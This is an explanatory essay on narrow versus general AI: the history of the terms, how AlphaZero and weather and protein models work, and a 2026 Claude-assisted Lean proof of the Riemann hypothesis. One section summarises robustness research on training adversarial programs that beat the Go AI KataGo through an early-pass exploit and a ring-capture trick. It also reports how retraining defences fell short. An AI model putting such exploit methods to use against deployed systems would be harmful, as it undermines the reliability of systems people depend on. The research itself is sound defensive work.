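# Will narrow AI keep outperforming humans while general AI stays undefined and distant?

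## The claim, its parts and its terms

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess engine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, though writers disagree about how broad and how good those abilities must be, and whether the machine needs a body. A common forecast is that machines will keep overtaking people in one domain after another while each machine remains a specialist. People who hold this view also say that AGI is a long way off, because nobody can say what it is and because truly matching a human being would require sight, hearing and touch working together.

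In 2021, a panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) came close to this view in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* The panel classed all of the leading applications of the day as narrow AI and judged then-current methods to be far from fully general systems. It added that machines would "perhaps" never gain common sense or general intelligence without a tighter coupling to the physical world, a qualifier that the everyday form of the forecast leaves out.

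### Five propositions

It is easy to agree with the forecast as a mood. Assessing it is harder, because it bundles five separate claims:

1. Specialised systems beat people in many domains and will beat them in more.
2. Today's AI systems are specialised.
3. AGI has no agreed definition.
4. Full equivalence to a human needs integrated sensory grounding, that is, a connection between a system's internal states and the world through several senses working together.
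5. AGI is therefore distant.

Any of these can be true while others are false. For example, breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) varies separately from performance (how well it does each, compared with people). A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models could barely write but were general, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). So specialised machines could keep outperforming people even if unspecialised ones also existed, and every system on the market could be both specialised and mediocre.

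The state of today's systems also does not settle how long that state will last. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, could only play Go, but AI100 noted that the method used to produce it was general. A field can have general methods for some time before anyone builds a general system with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, told TRT World, when GPT-4 was still among the most advanced models, that the leading systems were already general but too weak at long tasks and physical ones to replace human labour fully. Someone who agrees with him rejects the claim that today's systems are specialised, but can still think that full human equivalence is decades away.

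Whether the term "general AI" has a definition is a separate question from how far away the technology is. A threshold can be close, or already passed, while people still disagree about where it lies. American agencies put the edge of space at about 80 kilometres and the international air-sports federation puts it at 100, but a rocket on its way to orbit passes both lines within minutes. A clearly defined goal, such as a crewed landing on Mars, can still be far away.

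The remaining part of the claim is the "therefore", and most of the argument depends on it. The inference needs four premises: AGI means full equivalence to a human; full equivalence needs integrated sensory grounding; today's systems lack such grounding; and supplying it will take a long time. The forecast explicitly states only the need for grounding. Calling today's systems specialised doesn't establish that they lack it, since a self-driving car is specialised and has excellent sensors.

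The premise about what AGI means is the most problematic, because it conflicts with the complaint that AGI has no agreed definition. A forecaster who says the term is unsettled can't also rely on one meaning of it. If a definition counts only cognitive tasks (work that a person can do entirely through a computer), a machine could qualify without matching any human at physical tasks, which need movement or touch. The claim about senses would then matter only if thinking itself depends on perception. The forecaster could consistently argue that AGI is distant on every definition in serious use, but that is a much stronger claim, and it would be refuted if an existing system met even one of those definitions.

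Many researchers don't seem to accept the premise that the missing ingredient will take a long time to find. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, and 66% said either that AGI exists already or that it could arrive within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. The poll is small and can't show who is right, but it does show that a person can think something basic is missing and still expect AGI soon.

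Another inference, often unstated, is from victories in single domains to the date of AGI. Optimists see each victory as a step towards AGI. Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, drew the opposite lesson from the field's first decades. He wrote that researchers in the 1960s had expected programs for chess or algebra to be big steps towards machines that think, but that these turned out to be small steps. If he was right, further victories over human champions are little help in predicting when AGI will come. They support neither "soon" nor "distant", since AGI could arrive by some other route.

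### Where the words came from

The oldest pair of terms in this dispute, "weak" and "strong" AI, concerns understanding rather than breadth. The philosopher John Searle defined both in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Even a program this narrow would count as strong AI if it understood the stories, as its admirers claimed, but a machine with a far wider range that understood nothing would not.

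The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used "strong" to describe the range of a machine's intelligence. In a *Forbes* essay of August 2005, which Treder (2005) quotes in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, he defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples included programs that diagnose heart disease and programs that land aeroplanes. He now defined strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, a wording that also appears in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a digest of the same essay. Who first wrote "narrow AI" is less certain; Goertzel believed that he had picked it up from one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil's definition makes success part of the meaning, so a chess program that loses to people isn't narrow AI, and narrow AI matches or beats people by definition. The term is more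 useful if it refers only to how few tasks a system does, because whether the system does them well can then be tested.

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included organising a mine and planning a battle. He added that such systems would not have to be conscious or resemble the brain, and that real ones would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

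The phrase didn't catch on until other people came up with it independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He avoided Kurzweil's term "strong AI" because it implied that existing programs were weak, which he thought unfair to one like IBM's chess player Deep Blue, and because Searle had already given the phrase another meaning. Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005, but the publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) lists the hardcover as published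 on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007.

The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the goal as software that can solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud had asked only whether a machine could take over human work. So two of the earliest definitions of AGI already differed over whether it needs an inner life.

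Pennachin and Goertzel also distinguished general intelligence from human equivalence, which the forecast treats as the same thing. Human intelligence, they argued, is "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social setting, because evolution equipped them for some problems and not others. They thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to pass for a person in a conversation about ageing or having the flu. They did not count that against its general intelligence, because they considered imitating a human sufficient but not necessary to show it. The claim that full human equivalence needs senses could therefore be correct and still have little bearing on AGI as they used the term.

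### How current systems work

Most of the present argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its basic output is a set of probabilities for missing or upcoming words. In AI100's example, a model given the opening "I really enjoyed reading your" should rate "book" as much more likely than "bicycle". Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a typical large model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens of text, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report.

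Pre-training is the first stage of that process. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjust its numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct tokens. The result is a general-purpose model, a single trained model that people apply to many unrelated tasks. The term "general-purpose" describes how people use the model and doesn't imply that it is AGI.

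In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. AlphaGo's reward depended only on whether it won or lost the game. Developers now use the same technique on language models after pre-training, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems or code that passes its tests.

A multimodal model trains on several kinds of input, such as text, images, sound and video. This gives it something like sight and hearing, though people dispute whether it amounts to sensory grounding. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

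A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and with people. A score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts agents into unfamiliar interactive environments, where they must work out the goal without written instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

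### Who holds what

The AI100 panel of 2021 comes nearest to holding the whole claim, though it did not object to the definition of AGI and it wrote before ChatGPT existed. Others hold parts of it. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term lacks a precise meaning and refers to no imminent technology. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers large language models a dead end and is building world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that today's machines are not yet AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025) reports that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it unlikely or very unlikely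 that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has maintained since 2023 that AGI is already here. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took the same view in September 2026, when Astra came out. That November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk then went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived, which LeCun immediately disputed, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

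## How specialised systems beat people at single tasks

Of the five propositions, the claim that specialised systems beat people has the strongest record. Most of the famous wins of the past decade used the same method. Engineers pick a task with a fixed goal and find a score that a computer can calculate without human help, such as the result of a game or the gap between a predicted and a measured position. Then they supply a large amount of experience, either from a simulator that can run the task millions of times or from examples with known answers. A program searches through possible actions, adjusts a neural network to raise the score, or does both.

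Chess suits specialised systems because every game has a clear result and a computer can simulate millions of games. Running a good school suits them far less, because people disagree about how to measure success and nobody can simulate millions of schools.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the cleanest example, because its designers removed nearly everything specific to one game. Older chess programs such as Stockfish rate a position using features that people chose by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety, and then search a vast tree of continuations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced those features with a neural network and gave the program no knowledge of the game except its rules. The network takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

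$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The list $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates how the game will end, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The numbers in $\theta$ start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. They improve through a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, a series of simulated continuations from the current position. The search favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with high values.
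2. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it visited each move. The program picks its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, $z$.
4. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the network mispredicts the result. The second grows when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the numbers in $\theta$ small, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The improvement comes from the second term. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's initial guesses, and a network that has learned to copy the search gives the next search a better starting point.

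With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero's estimated rating passed Stockfish's after four hours. In shogi (Japanese chess) it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours. Silver and colleagues then played fully trained versions against the best available programs, at one minute per move, with these results from AlphaZero's side:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
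| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, another program, without losing. No human took part, so the comparison with people is indirect. But Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs had improved for twenty years since, which puts AlphaZero far above any human player. It also searched far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second compared with 70 million.

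The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. This is because each network takes in boards and outputs moves in one game's format, and training adjusts every number in it to predict results under that game's rules. The loss doesn't reward an idea, such as "don't commit too early", for also being useful elsewhere. A person who moves from chess to shogi already knows how to look ahead, what a sacrifice is and how to read a rule book. For AlphaZero, engineers wrote the new simulator, chose the encoding and restarted the training from random numbers.

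AlphaZero also needed an enormous amount of practice to beat Stockfish. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), which looks for ways to reduce the training such systems need, puts the amount at about 44 million games over nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 220,000, roughly a two-hundredth of that number.

### Proteins and weather

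Where nobody can write a perfect simulator, a system can learn from recorded data instead. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had spent decades measuring these shapes and depositing them in a public database, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from them to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The field already had a good way to score predictions, a biennial contest called CASP in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict the structures of proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

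Weather forecasting systems can learn from a long record of past weather. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to ten days ahead. Its developers compared it with the leading conventional forecast, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts computes from the physics of the atmosphere. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast (2024), which produces a range of possible forecasts with probabilities, beat the European centre's forecast of the same kind on 97.2% of 1,320 such combinations. Google released another successor, WeatherNext 2, in November 2025.

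Both margins are over earlier methods. "AI beats humans" is a loose description, because no unaided person can work out a protein's shape to within an atom's width or compute next week's pressure field. Both systems also depend on the earlier work they outperformed. AlphaFold needed the laboratory measurements, and the weather archive comes from combining old observations with a physics-based model. Using the same approach in a new science therefore depends on whether someone has already built a suitable archive.

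### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A high average score can hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from its own moves in those games, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query that network but not look inside it. They started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win, because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full-strength program and learn little.

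The first adversary exploited the rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that, a second adversary won by letting KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring and then capturing the whole group. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With KataGo at a search setting that made it play well above the best human level, the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

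The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it beats a program that beats professionals. A member of the team who was a strong player learned the ring trick from the game records. Using it without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

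KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- Training on attack positions stopped the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move.
- Nine rounds of attack and defence in alternation produced a KataGo that resisted all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary still won 42% at the same search setting.
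- A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78%. This counts against the theory that the usual network design, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, causes the weakness.

With that theory weakened, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes, because its opponent has the same habits. The defences partly worked. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at a low search setting but only 4% at a higher one, and defending against any single known attack took few resources. But the defences did not generalise from one ring to a slightly different ring, whereas a human novice can learn the defence from a short explanation and apply it to all of them.

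Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One could also expect the opposite, because Go is a game of attack and defence, it has few legal moves, and the programs are already far stronger than people. Either way, "superhuman" in these reports means better than people against ordinary opponents. That qualification matters little in weather forecasting, which has no opponent, but a great deal in fraud detection or warfare.

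### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that make forecasters overconfident. The first is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, which has often led people to see success at a single task as progress toward general intelligence. Mitchell's examples include journalists who hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's description of its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and the view of some people that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence.

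The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation, coined the term that Hubert Dreyfus later adapted as the "first-step fallacy". In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus described it as the belief that a single path runs from the earliest programs to true AI, and that every improvement, however trivial, is a step along it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing higher does reduce the distance to the moon, but it doesn't lead to building a rocket.

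Dreyfus saw the main obstacle to general AI as its lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets people cope with situations no one has prepared them for. Mitchell adds that deep learning networks often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons, and then fail when the data change. People can usually apply what they have learned in a new context, while machine learning has a whole subfield that tries to get systems to do this. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by human standards. DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging of domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus answered that charades, an easy party game for people, was much harder for AI because it requires acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking.

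The ring attack fits this account well, because KataGo had trained on millions of games and still lacked a concept that an amateur can learn in minutes.

Mitchell's argument shows that a narrow win need not be a step towards general AI, but it can't show that a narrow win never is one. That depends largely on what carries over to other tasks. AlphaZero's shogi network was useless for Go, but the method that produced it worked for both games, and reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage in training language models. Deep Blue's hand-tuned chess knowledge did not carry over in this way, and AlphaZero's designers abandoned that approach entirely. Both programs beat the best opposition of their day, so an observer could not have told from the match results alone which one contained a reusable idea. Mitchell's warning applies best to systems built for a single task, so GPT-3, which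 was never a specialist in the way that Deep Blue was, is a weak example for her case.

### Adding the specialists together

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as systems that perform tasks, or "services", rather than as one mind with goals. Research and development also consists of tasks, and as AI takes over more of them, developing new services becomes one of the services available. When an unfamiliar job comes up, the system as a whole builds a specialist for it. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection that does nearly everything people want done, at a superhuman level, without any single program that can do it all.

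In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, an industry can have general capability, much as a manufacturer and its suppliers can make an airliner that no single person could.

Drexler's proposal accepts Dreyfus's and Mitchell's point about any single victory. A chess engine, a protein predictor and a weather model are three specialists, and a thousand more would still leave gaps wherever nobody had thought to build one. The proposal therefore depends on a service that can build specialists to fill those gaps. For AlphaZero, human engineers chose the goal, recognised that the result of a game could serve as a score, wrote the simulator and decided when the program was good enough. A service that could do this for any new task would have to understand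 unfamiliar problems, notice when a score was measuring the wrong thing, and find data where no organised dataset exists. Critics of narrow AI say these abilities are missing, so the proposal moves the hard part from the specialists to the service that builds them.

Specialised systems could keep succeeding even if general capability arrives soon, provided that people are willing to attribute that capability to a collection of systems. Suppose that in 2035 every deployed system is a specialist, and software can produce new specialists within hours of a request. Someone who inspected the systems one at a time would report that AI was still narrow, while someone who looked at what the whole industry could do might call it general. An employer deciding whether to hire a person would care mostly about what the whole industry could do.

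### Specialisation as the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argued in February 2026 that the field should stop aiming at generality. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, proposes replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. It would be judged by how quickly it learns new skills, so it would not need to have them at the start.

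Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good at chess only relative to other humans, because programs that are easy to write by today's standards beat him. In their view, evolution shaped people for a small set of tasks, and people feel general because they can't see what they are missing. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

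The reply counters the claim that a brain could learn anything computable, but it is weaker evidence that people are specialists in the everyday sense. Generality is about the range of things someone can do, and Carlsen's result against a chess engine measures only his performance at chess. He can also drive, cook and learn languages, which the engine cannot do.

Two main arguments support specialised machines. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. The second argument is negative transfer, which occurs when tasks learned by the same network interfere with each other, as they can when they compete for its capacity. A system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry should therefore do worse at each than a specialist.

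The theorem proves too little to support this argument. It averages over every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about share a great deal of structure: objects persist, causes precede effects, and language can describe subjects as different as proteins and laundry. A learner that exploits this structure can be good at a wide range of useful tasks and perform worse only on problems nobody has. Negative transfer does occur, but by the paper's own account, tasks with a common structure can also help one another, so experiments must determine which effect is larger. In mathematics, specialised systems did not stay ahead for long. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and general-purpose models reached gold-medal level a year later.

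Goldfeder and colleagues say that a generalist won't match the specialist at protein folding unless it specialises internally, for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Many large models work that way. But if internal division of labour counts as specialisation, a single model that did everything well would confirm the thesis, and it becomes hard to say what would refute it.

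AlphaZero is a good test of the proposed measure. It went from random play to better than Stockfish in four hours, but it played two hundred human lifetimes of games in that time. Generating those games alone took 20,000 chip-hours, on 5,000 chips. A ranking by "speed" could put AlphaZero above every human or far below a bright ten-year-old, depending on whether the judge counts time, games or computing. The paper sensibly proposes measuring speed and efficiency under realistic resource limits, but it doesn't specify the limits. François Chollet's earlier definition of intelligence, which SAI resembles, addresses this problem by accounting for prior knowledge and experience.

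The paper also leaves "utility" undefined, though that word determines which tasks outside the human range count. Its target is broader than its call for specialisation suggests. The paper rejects several definitions of AGI as inconsistent because they claim generality while covering only what humans do. SAI drops the word "general" but covers everything humans do, including physical tasks, and more. Each finished skill may be specialised, but the system that acquires it must be able to learn nearly anything, including tasks for which nobody has supplied a score or a simulator. Most people waiting for AGI would be satisfied with a machine that met this definition.

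## Whether today's general-purpose models are still narrow

Mathematics is the clearest case of general-purpose models catching up with specialised ones. In 2024 the AI systems that did best at competition mathematics were specialised. Two years later a mathematician working with a general-purpose model proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the subject. That is evidence against the claim that today's AI systems are specialised, but it can't refute it alone, since a machine that did only mathematics would still be narrow.

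### From Olympiad specialists to research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof looked for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned much as AlphaZero had, but was rewarded for proofs that passed the check instead of for winning games. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in all. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

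At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, enough for a gold medal, from language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model extra training and hints for this kind of problem, so it was not purely general-purpose. For 2026, companies reported perfect scores. These are their own figures, and a perfect score doesn't show how far a system's ability exceeds what the contest requires. Olympiad problems also have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, which isn't true of research problems.

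### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, estimates how many there are up to $x$. If $\pi(x)$ is the true number, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant $C$ and every $x$ from 2 upwards,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

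For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 78,627, an error of about 130. The square root of a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the problem differently in 1859, using the zeta function, which extends the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ to complex numbers $s$. He conjectured that every $s at which this function equals zero has real part ½, except for the negative even integers. A generalised version makes the same claim about a family of related functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

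On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved both versions with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and a Lean proof, but no ordinary paper. The Lean proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

### What the Lean checks establish

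A Lean proof consists of a precisely stated theorem and a chain of steps leading to it. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. A kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

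The day after the announcement, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, issued a joint statement. Mint (2026) quotes its verdict: "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The checkers behind it included two programs, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reported four results the same day:

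- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any gap or extra assumption in the proof would have shown up in this list.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when he replayed the proof through it.
- A separately written kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend.

He ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A kernel returns the same result whoever starts it, so using Claude Code did not make the checks circular. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others also ran their own checks.

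Lean can't check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the famous problem or only resembles it, as the Hindustan Times pointed out before the certification. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, twenty months earlier, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof could therefore be wrong only if a short public definition contained an error that specialists had missed, or if several separate kernels failed on the same step.

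### What the human contributed

Alpöge built on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov wanted to limit the number of solutions, $N$, that a certain kind of equation can have. He constructed a polynomial of degree $d$ that equals zero at every solution, and does so $m$ times over, in the sense that $(x-3)^2$ is zero twice over at $x = 3$. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so

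$$mN \le d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

The larger $m$ is, the tighter the limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the argument does not carry over to primes directly. Alpöge replaced the derivatives with a series of linked transformations, and he credits Claude with finding the right number of links, the Hindustan Times reported.

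By his own account, he pointed the project in a promising direction, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?* Claude's collaborator had a doctorate from Princeton and had wanted to solve this problem since his student days, so the proof is not evidence of what the model would do for someone without that background.

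The machine checks don't show who had which idea. The only detailed evidence comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who announced the result the week the company went public. He has denied that the timing was cynical, and his note openly describes his own confusion as well as praising Claude's brilliance. Even so, the public record does not support a claim as strong as "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis."

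### What mathematicians have still to understand

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but said that, as of early December, no human fully understood the proof, International Business Times reported. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The same day that proof was released, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome whose doctorate Conrad had supervised, released an unfinished proof of his own, after working on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad thought Masullo's proof was credible and free of major gaps. If it holds up, the problem could also be solved without AI.

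On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean code that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter than the original. By the next day Rubinstein had run it through six kernels, all of which accepted it. His guide for human readers still needs a lot of work. The 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, which rests on thirteen numbered assumptions. The Lean code covers what those assumptions are needed for, but the guide doesn't yet prove any of them outright in ordinary mathematical language.

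On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement one of "enormous historic significance" and predicted that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution but has not said whether it will pay. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The theorem is as certain as software can make it, but mathematicians have barely begun the process that normally turns a proof into shared knowledge.

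### Whether skill in mathematics implies breadth

The proof was one of many recent successes. People have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regarded as a step towards proving it.

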